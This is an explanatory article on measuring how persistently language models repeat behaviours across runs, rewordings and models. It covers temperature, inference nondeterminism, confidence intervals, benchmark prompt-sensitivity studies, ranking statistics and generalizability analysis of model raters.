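# Persistence of AI model behaviours across reworded prompts and across models: how it is measured

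## What it means for a model's behaviour to persist

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. It can answer the same question differently a minute later, or when the wording changes slightly, and another company's model may or may not give any of the same answers. Researchers who report that a model makes an error, states an opinion or breaks a rule therefore have to establish how regularly it does so, and whether other models do it too. Persistence is how reliably one model repeats a behaviour when prompts are repeated or reworded, and convergence is the extent to which different models show the same behaviour.

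A behaviour can persist across repeats of the same prompt, across rewordings, or across models, and each requires a separate test. Suppose a researcher asks one model for a random number from 1 to 10 ten times, in the same words, and it answers 7 nine times. This shows how the model responds to that one wording. The researcher then writes ten different wordings, such as "choose any whole number from one to ten", and sends each of them once. If 7 comes up less often, the habit depended partly on the original wording. Sending the original prompt once to each of ten models tests whether the models agree. Even if all ten answer 7, one answer per model can't show that any of them would answer 7 again.

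Experiments show that models can share a favourite answer without each giving it consistently. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made this request 100 times per setting to six models, and 7 was the favourite of all six. But at the most random setting, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in every English run and in only 57% of the French, 54% of the Spanish and 34% of the Japanese ones. (A translation is a bigger change than a rewording, but the request is the same.) Ten models could also each repeat the same number every time without agreeing with one another. Even when models do agree, the agreement may not extend to a similar question. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), 7 was the most common answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and condition, but no number dominated when the range ran to 100. There, 42 led most often, while 73 came first in 6 combinations, 47 in 2 and 37 in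 1.

A behaviour here is anything a model does that a researcher can score in its output, such as a wrong answer, a stated opinion, an invented name or a forbidden action. A run is one answer sampled from a model to one prompt, and repeating the same prompt gives more runs. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the prompt's meaning. Query variation is broader and covers any planned change to a prompt's wording, format, surface details (such as names) or surrounding context.

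Whether a rewording has kept the meaning is an important judgement. "Name a lucky number" might well produce more 7s, but it asks for something else. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on splitting the variation in model ratings into variance components (the shares due to item, wording, model and chance), treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than a different prompt.

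A persistent answer may also be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer, in meaning if not in words, in all 15 sampled runs. Such errors are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 runs on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at least 80% of the runs agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was right slightly more often.

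### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a single step. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score z by the temperature T, taking the exponential, and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T). A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model repeats the calculation on the longer text, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

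Temperature controls how random the draw is. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service program choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay fixed while the temperature changes. The last column below shows the chance that ten runs would all choose the top action, calculated by raising the first probability to the tenth power.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Same top action in ten runs |
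|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | about 25% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | about 1% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | about 0.04% |

Persistence over runs, then, belongs to a model at a given temperature, and a figure for it means little without that setting.

At temperature 0, the program always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). Using this setting to remove chance can make two nearly identical tendencies look like opposite and perfectly persistent behaviours. If a model answers "true" with probability 0.51 to one question and 0.49 to another, then at temperature 0 it always answers "true" to the first and never to the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using temperature 0 unless it is itself the object of study. In Miller's worked case, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly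 from 0 to 1 across questions, moving from temperature 1 to 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Even greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt on a live service. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) traced the problem in practice to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which changes with demand, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, the resulting rounding difference can change which one is picked.

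Horace He and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". How much this variation matters depends on what a researcher scores. The full text varied widely, but the stated birthplace hardly changed, since Queens is in New York City.

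Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 texts identical, though a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds with it instead of 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists the type and number of processors as further causes, and offers a faster fix that makes the order of addition depend only on the shape of the calculation. The problem also occurs above temperature 0, because rounding shifts the token probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator does not help, as Hydari and Iqbal note, because the seed governs only the draw from those probabilities. Researchers who query a commercial model usually cannot control the batch size, the processors or the order of addition.

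### Where a habit can enter

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers when it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference or reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

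A habit that many models share could come from pretraining or post-training. Coronado-Blázquez took the popularity of 7 as a sign of bias in the training data. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compares 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and in all 15 pairs the choice of numbers was less even after tuning. Pretraining text may still supply the candidates, but post-training evidently sharpens the preference. Ding suspects that post-training also contributes to GPT-4.1's confident errors by concentrating probability on one answer without making it more likely to be right, but did not test this.

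### Rates and their uncertainty

The basic measure of persistence is the behaviour's rate, meaning the share of runs that show it. If a behaviour appears in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. Over many repeated experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Seven runs out of 10 give an interval from 42% to 98%, which barely narrows down the true rate, while 700 out of 1,000 give 67% to 73%.

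This textbook interval, the Wald interval, is unreliable near 0% and 100%, which is where strongly persistent behaviours lie. If a behaviour appears in ten runs out of ten, the Wald interval is 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary successes and failures, is 72% to 100% for the same data. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found that at high rates and with fewer than 50 observations, nominal 95% Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Anglin recommends the Wilson interval or a closely related one.

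Both intervals assume independent answers, and here language-model studies easily go wrong. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers by running each of 100 prompts ten times. The ten answers to one prompt share whatever made that prompt easy, leading or ambiguous, so the tenth adds much less than the first did. Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people from one neighbourhood, and they correct for it with the design effect:

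design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and r is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 1,000 answers give about as much information as 182 independent ones. A measured rate of 70% then has an interval of 63% to 77% instead of 67% to 73%. All 1,000 answers would count in full if r were 0, but they would amount to only 100 observations, each copied ten times, if r were 1.

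A correlation of 0.5 between repeated runs is, if anything, low. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the benchmark's balanced half, correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Further runs barely help, because repeating one prompt can never provide more information than 1/r independent answers, where r is the correlation. At r = 0.5, that limit is two. For an average over many prompts, adding prompts improves precision far more than adding runs, although only repeated runs can show how a model behaves on one particular prompt.

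Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated ones. Miller examined MGSM, a mathematics test that asks 250 questions in ten languages each. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and grouping the versions of each question gave 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the grouped standard error was three times the ungrouped one. A study that asks each question in ten paraphrases has the same structure as MGSM, so it needs the same correction.

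Comparisons between models are an exception. When every model answers the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower all their scores, and subtracting one model's score from another's removes much of that shared difficulty. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), the 2,400 answers have an effective sample size of 407 for comparisons between groups of prompts, but applying the same correction to comparisons between models would exaggerate the uncertainty.

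When no simple formula gives the interval, researchers use a bootstrap. A computer draws n observations at random, with replacement, from the original n, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the rate, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of related observations. If a study has 100 questions, each in ten wordings with ten runs per wording, the computer draws 100 questions with replacement and includes all 100 answers each time it draws a question. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked models from 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups. Drawing by group widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged.

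It can be hard to decide what to treat as a group. The prompts in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shared sentence templates, so the strictest analysis resampled templates first and then items within them. But one experiment had only three templates and another four, too few to say much about templates in general, and the paper reports the intervals for both methods. Anglin's simulations point to a similar weakness. With 20 groups of about 30 texts each, a cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value about 92% of the time, even after an adjustment for small samples. Also resampling texts within each chosen group raised this to about 95%.

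### What chance would produce

Even a precise rate of agreement has to be compared with a null, which is the amount of agreement or similarity to expect if the effect under study were absent. For example, if two strangers each mark six numbers out of 49 at random on a lottery ticket, they will have at least one number in common 56% of the time, so one shared number is no sign that they conferred. Sharing all six would suggest that they did, because the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 14 million.

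People often misjudge what score chance alone would produce, so researchers usually simulate it. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) scores how evenly a source uses the 49 numbers, from 6 for one repeated ticket to 49 for perfectly equal use. Simulated fair draws of 39 tickets have a median score of 41.5, not the 49 one might expect, because 39 tickets are too few for the numbers to even out. Real Polish draws scored near 41. A model with that score over 39 tickets would look just like a fair lottery on this measure.

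The null hypothesis also has to fit the claim. If ten models each chose a number from 1 to 10 independently and with equal probability, all ten would choose 7 about once in ten billion attempts. Ten 7s would therefore rule out that kind of choice, but would not show whether the cause was common training data, similar post-training or something in the request. Equal probability is the wrong assumption for test questions, because two models that each answer 90% correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, even if their developers built them separately. Evidence of a deeper connection has to come from agreement beyond what their accuracy implies, such as giving the same wrong answers. Longer texts almost never match word for word, so they need a null hypothesis about similarity instead.

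## Benchmark questions asked in different words and formats

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with answer keys. Most benchmarks present each question to every model in a single prompt format, so a score describes a model's behaviour only under that format. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers found that changing only the layout or the wording of the prompt sometimes moved scores by tens of points.

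Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules for building a prompt from labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after each label, the spacing, the capitalisation and the numbering of options. They treated two formats as equivalent if they had the same structure and labels. When a model sorted short passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score 25%.

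For each of 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues drew ten prompt formats at random and computed the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for Meta's open-weight model LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In a wider search over 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for the larger LLaMA-2-70B. Adding formats can widen the spread but not narrow it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks, so spreads from studies that test different numbers of formats are not comparable.

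Format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues ran 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. In a small test of four OpenAI models on recognising homophones, GPT-3.5-Turbo came first under one instruction and last under another with the same meaning.

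### Making rewordings and checking them

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each benchmark's original instruction and generated new ones in three ways. The model rephrased the instruction directly, described the task and then wrote instructions from that description, or did the same description and writing in three separate calls. An annotator read every result and kept those that were coherent and still fitted the task. These made up 90% of the instructions for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so about one in eight was rejected. A second annotator looked at 375 instructions, and both annotators accepted more than 85% of them. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that later studies could skip the manual check, but doing so would leave the faulty instructions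 in.

Whether two texts mean the same can depend on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about tying up a boat. Benchmarks allow a more practical test because they have an answer key. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a changed question if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. (Moral questions have no answer key, so studies of them need other checks.)

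Romanou and colleagues applied this test to typos, deleted minor words, and words split apart or run together, the changes most likely to do damage. Three experts labelled 35 examples of each change on each benchmark. GPT-5 judged a larger set of 2,400 and found five failures, such as a broken "greater than". Three annotators also rated paraphrases written by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, with some deliberately bad ones mixed in to anchor the low end. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

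A question can pass this test and still be harder to read. At Brittlebench's default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, a much higher rate than in ordinary careless typing.

### Measuring whether a ranking holds

Three common statistics give different numbers for the same change. Suppose three models rank A, B, C under one instruction and B, A, C under another.

Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's W, which treats the instructions as judges. With m instructions and n models, add up each model's ranks to get R_i, take the mean R̄ of these sums, and compute

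W = 12 Σ(R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

In the example, the sums are 3, 3 and 6, their mean is 4, and W = 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75. W is 1 if all instructions give the same ranking and falls towards 0 as the rankings agree less.

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings at a time. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. In the example, this is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Two of the three pairs in the example keep their order, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. The same swap therefore scores 0.75, 0.5 or 0.33, depending on the measure.

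On LMENTRY, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 across ten tasks, so model rankings agreed only weakly from one instruction to another. On the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks, W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because Mizrahi and colleagues tested each instruction on 100 questions. At that sample size, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

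### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Both studies used rigid scoring. For the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, so "The answer is B" would be marked wrong if the key was "B". Sclar and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring, in which a program picks the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model never writes an answer, and if a prompt makes it likely to begin with a full sentence, those probabilities may not reliably predict the answer it would have written.

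Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such scoring methods. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instruction and answer format but kept the question the same. They scored the answers by the usual rules, then again with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and asked whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

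On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also varied less between templates with the judge. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between templates for the same models under both methods, and the result of a separate human check on 50 questions per benchmark.

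| Benchmark | Correlation, likelihood or rule-based scoring | Correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

MATH shows that a judge is not essential. Its scoring program uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were already stable.

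The case is weaker on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 there across all seven models, but it falls to 0.50 among the four open-weight models, the only ones on which likelihood scoring could be used. Adding three commercial models that mostly score higher makes the ranking easier to reproduce without making any individual model's scores more stable.

In the human check, Gemma-2 answered 48% of the GPQA questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Twelve templates are a demanding test, since an answer with a 95% chance of being right each time would be right in all 12 only 54% of the time. But a model's total score can stay almost constant while individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether a particular error persists.

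Sclar and colleagues had already found that the scoring method mattered. One small format change, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the answer had to begin with the expected text, but in only 11% under likelihood scoring. Hua and colleagues did not rerun the LLaMA-2 models, so the extreme spreads reported in 2023 may have been partly real for those models, though they are a poor guide to newer ones.

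### Changing the question itself

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond when benchmark questions are reworded. Each item was reworded in two ways. For the first version, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms but kept technical terms. For the second, a grammar program found the subject, verb and object of each sentence, a set of rules determined which transformations were possible (such as active to passive), and Llama applied one of them.

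On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and changing the syntax lowered it by 1.6. The answer format stayed the same, so rigid answer matching probably doesn't explain the drops. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for syntax. With 23 models, a tau of 0.98 means that two or three of the 253 pairs switched order. Rankings changed more on SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases, where the lowest tau was 0.87, or about 16 switched pairs.

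Some of the synonyms probably changed the meaning. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the question asks which approach expresses an idea of Abraham Maslow's, and the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which is not its name. The paper reports no human check of the rewrites.

The size of the losses is consistent with the rewriting having damaged some questions. If it turned one MMLU question in six into a pure guess among four options, a model that scored 86.1% before would lose 10.2 points, and one that scored 38.8% would lose 2.3. GPT-OSS-120b and Gemma-3-1B, which had those scores, lost 9.7 and 2.7 points. Models that had memorised the original wording could produce the same pattern, so these figures can't show which explanation is right. Kostić and colleagues take the larger models' greater losses on MMLU as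 a sign that they are less robust there, but those models may have lost more simply because they had more correct answers to lose.

In Brittlebench, first released in March 2026 and revised in October, Romanou and colleagues let the models reason freely and then took the answer from a marked final line. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

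| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing, dropped words | Padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

All of these models except GPT-5 lost less than a point when the questions were paraphrased. Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.8 points when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary of the questions, but 9.3 in the MMLU experiment by Kostić and colleagues. The two experiments used different benchmarks and reworded different text. GPT-4o paraphrased only the question, whereas Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options, where many technical names appear. Romanou and colleagues caution that paraphrasing by a language model may standardise the language and make a question easier.

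Some of the drops in score from padding still look like formatting failures. With example questions in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 33% to 11% when five quotation marks were added before and after the text. That is well below the score expected from guessing, so in many cases the model probably gave no answer that the program could read.

The effect of typos and missing words is harder to dismiss, because it appears in every model and these changes almost never alter the correct answer. Reasoning step by step helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss under three such changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

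Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which leaves the Spearman correlation between the two rankings at 0.94. In prompts without examples, the average correlations were 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with line breaks or quotation marks.

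Sound scoring removes most of the effect that instruction phrasing and option labels have on a recent model's total score. Damaging the text of the question still lowers scores. Replacing words with synonyms does too, but it is unclear how often the new words changed the question's meaning. Models with similar scores can still switch ranks, and individual answers change more often than total scores do.

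### Splitting the variation into item, wording and run

Romanou and colleagues also ask what share of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Y depends on the item, the wording and the run. The derivation uses the law of total variance twice. Under this law, the total variance of numbers sorted into groups equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups.

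First, group the answers by item and wording together. The answers inside a group differ only by run, so

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance between runs.

Next, take those group averages and group them by item. Their variance splits into the variance of the item averages and the average variance between wordings of the same item. Substituting this into the first equation gives

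total variance = item difficulty + wording + run.

Consider two items, each in two wordings. The model always answers the first correctly, and it answers the second correctly in one wording and never in the other. Three answers in four are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The item averages are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from the overall mean of 0.75, so the item component is 0.25² = 0.0625. The wording variance is 0 for the first item and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125. Repeated runs never differ, so the run component is 0:

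0.1875 = 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0

Wording accounts for two thirds of the total.

This calculation assumed that we know what further runs would show, but Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once. If the second item were really a coin flip in both wordings, and the model happened to get one right and one wrong, the four recorded answers would be the same as above. But the true split would be 0.1875 = 0.0625 + 0 + 0.125, with all of the supposed wording effect due to chance. With one run per wording, the wording component includes any chance variation, which is why Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound. Setting the temperature to 0, as they did for Claude, reduces this variation but does not remove it on a live service. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for repeated ratings, makes similar splits from repeated measurements.

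By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. "Wording" here includes typos and padding as well as paraphrases, and harsher changes would automatically raise its share. The measure can also miss instability, because a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves Y at 0.

### How many rewordings are enough

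Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, decide how many rewordings of a prompt to test by first setting a margin of error and a level of confidence. They suggest testing enough rewordings that the average score has at least a 90% chance of lying within 1 percentage point of the average over all possible rewordings. The variance of the scores should be equally close to its true value.

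Nobody can run all possible rewordings, so Lior and colleagues estimate how many are enough. They run one fairly cheap model on 100 random rewordings and treat its average score as the true average. For each smaller number n, they draw subsets of n rewordings and record how far each subset's average is from the average of all 100. They choose the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of these errors is at most 1 point. They then test every model on n random rewordings and report the distribution of its scores.

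The number of rewordings needed, n, depends on how much a model's score varies between them. Across five models and three benchmarks, the variances that Lior and colleagues report correspond to standard deviations from under 1 point to about 7. By the usual formula for the error of an average, n must be at least (1.645 × standard deviation / margin)². A standard deviation of 1 point then requires 3 rewordings, 3 points require 25, and 7.1 points require about 138. The method can never return more than 100, because a subset containing all 100 rewordings matches their average exactly, so it will set the number too low for very sensitive models.

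These variances come only partly from wording. On the multiple-choice tests, Lior and colleagues also changed the order and labels of the options, and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, each resampling used a different selection of questions. They also ran GPT-4o at temperature 1, where answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this random variation alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points. Repeating some prompts unchanged would show how much it contributed.

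Researchers can save compute by using a smaller model to estimate how many rewordings they need. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many rewordings as Llama-3.3-70B on all three benchmarks, so its number was also enough for the larger model. A researcher who cannot run that many can use fewer and report a wider margin of error. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rewordings, a margin of 2 points needs a quarter as many as a margin of 1 point.

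## Repeated ratings of the same text: separating prompt, model and chance

Researchers increasingly use language models to score texts such as essays, company reports and other models' answers. Rating suits the study of persistence because the text can stay the same while the model and the instructions change. A researcher can give one essay to several models, word the instructions in several ways, and run each combination several times to separate the effect of wording from chance.

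### Splitting a score into its sources

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a standard way to analyse such ratings. The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, in this case the texts. A facet is any condition of rating that could acceptably have been different, such as the prompt, the model or the run. The researcher then estimates how far the scores would have stayed the same under other acceptable conditions.

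Suppose two models each score three emails for politeness.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Email B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Email C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Model 2 is stricter by one point on average. If the models differed only in strictness, the gap would be one point on every email, and the scores would be 5.5 and 4.5 for A, 4 and 3 for B, and 2.5 and 1.5 for C. The actual scores for A and C differ from these values by half a point. These half-point differences are the interaction between text and model, meaning that how much higher one email scores than another depends on the model. With only one run each, the differences also include chance.

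The squared leftovers add up to 1. Dividing by 2, the number of leftovers that can vary freely once the averages are fixed, gives a leftover variance of 0.5. The email averages of 5, 3.5 and 2 have a variance of 2.25, but some of that comes from the leftovers. Each email average combines two scores, which halves the leftover variance to 0.25, so the emails themselves account for 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. The model averages have a variance of 0.5 and each combines three scores, so the models themselves account for 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 0.33.

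This is a crossed design, because every model rates every text. (In the analysis of Brittlebench by Romanou and colleagues, each item had its own wordings instead.) It is also a random-effects analysis. It treats the texts and models as draws from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary.

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* extends the method to prompts and runs. It uses simulated data, so its numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about any real model. In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time. Three models each score every request from 0 to 5, five times under each of four versions of the instructions, which makes 7,200 ratings.

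| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.089 | 67.5% | Some texts score higher across all conditions |
| Prompt | 0.053 | 3.3% | Some prompts give higher scores overall |
| Model | 0.077 | 4.8% | Some models are stricter overall |
| Text × prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% | Prompts change which texts score better |
| Text × model | 0.154 | 9.5% | Models disagree about which texts are better |
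| Prompt × model | 0.009 | 0.5% | A prompt raises scores more in some models |
| Text × prompt × model | 0.072 | 4.5% | One prompt and model together favour certain texts |
| Run | 0.108 | 6.7% | Chance, plus anything unexplained |

A small run component means that ratings change little when the same prompt is repeated. If the text × prompt component is small, the order of the texts also changes little when the prompt is reworded, and if the text × model component is small, the models largely agree on that order.

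### Why more runs cannot settle a disagreement between models

Researchers often check a model rater by running it several times and calculating Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement scores 1. For five runs of a single model and prompt, the simulated data give a median alpha of 0.93, which researchers would normally consider excellent. But if a model gives a text an unusual rating, it tends to repeat that rating in every run, and the repetition counts as agreement in alpha.

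The reliability coefficient, also called the generalizability coefficient, counts such opinions as error. It is the share of variance in the averaged scores that comes from the texts. With p prompts, m models and r runs of each combination,

reliability = T / (T + TP/p + TM/m + TPM/(pm) + R/(pmr))

where T is the text variance, TP, TM and TPM are its interactions with prompt and model, and R is the run variance. A model's overall strictness does not appear, because it moves every text equally and leaves their order unchanged.

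A single rating has a reliability of 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74. Running the same model five times divides only the last term by five, which raises the result to 0.78. Even with unlimited runs, which remove that term completely, reliability stops at 1.089/1.367 = 0.80. Adding a second model, with one run each, halves the last three terms:

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.077 + 0.036 + 0.054) = 0.83

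Two ratings from two models are therefore more reliable than any number of ratings from one model under one prompt. The table applies the same formula to other designs.

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
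| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Strictness matters when a score has to reach a pass mark, or when a researcher compares averages from studies that used different models. The dependability coefficient accounts for strictness by adding the prompt, model and prompt × model variances to the error, each divided by the number of prompts, models or combinations. For a single rating, the coefficient is 0.67.

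### What real ratings show

Real essay scores give almost the same reliabilities as the simulation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each at temperature 0.7. Differences between essays on the same topic made up 56.7% of the variance, model strictness 16.7%, disagreement between models about particular essays 14.3%, chance between runs 7.8%, and essay topics the rest. With these components, the formula gives a reliability of 0.72 for one rating, 0.80 for unlimited runs of one model, and 0.84 for one run from each of two models. All the ratings used the same instructions, so these figures leave out any error due to the prompt.

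The models differed widely in strictness. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Their scores still correlated almost equally well with the human marks, at 0.50 and 0.53, because a constant difference does not affect a correlation. For absolute scores, the dependability of a single rating comes to only 0.59.

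A model's strictness persists across runs but not across versions. Lowering the temperature to 0 changed each model's average score by at most 9 points, but replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average by 133. Paraphrasing the instructions hardly changed the models' order of strictness on the Portuguese essays (Kendall's tau 0.89), but changed it much more on a separate set of English essays (tau 0.56).

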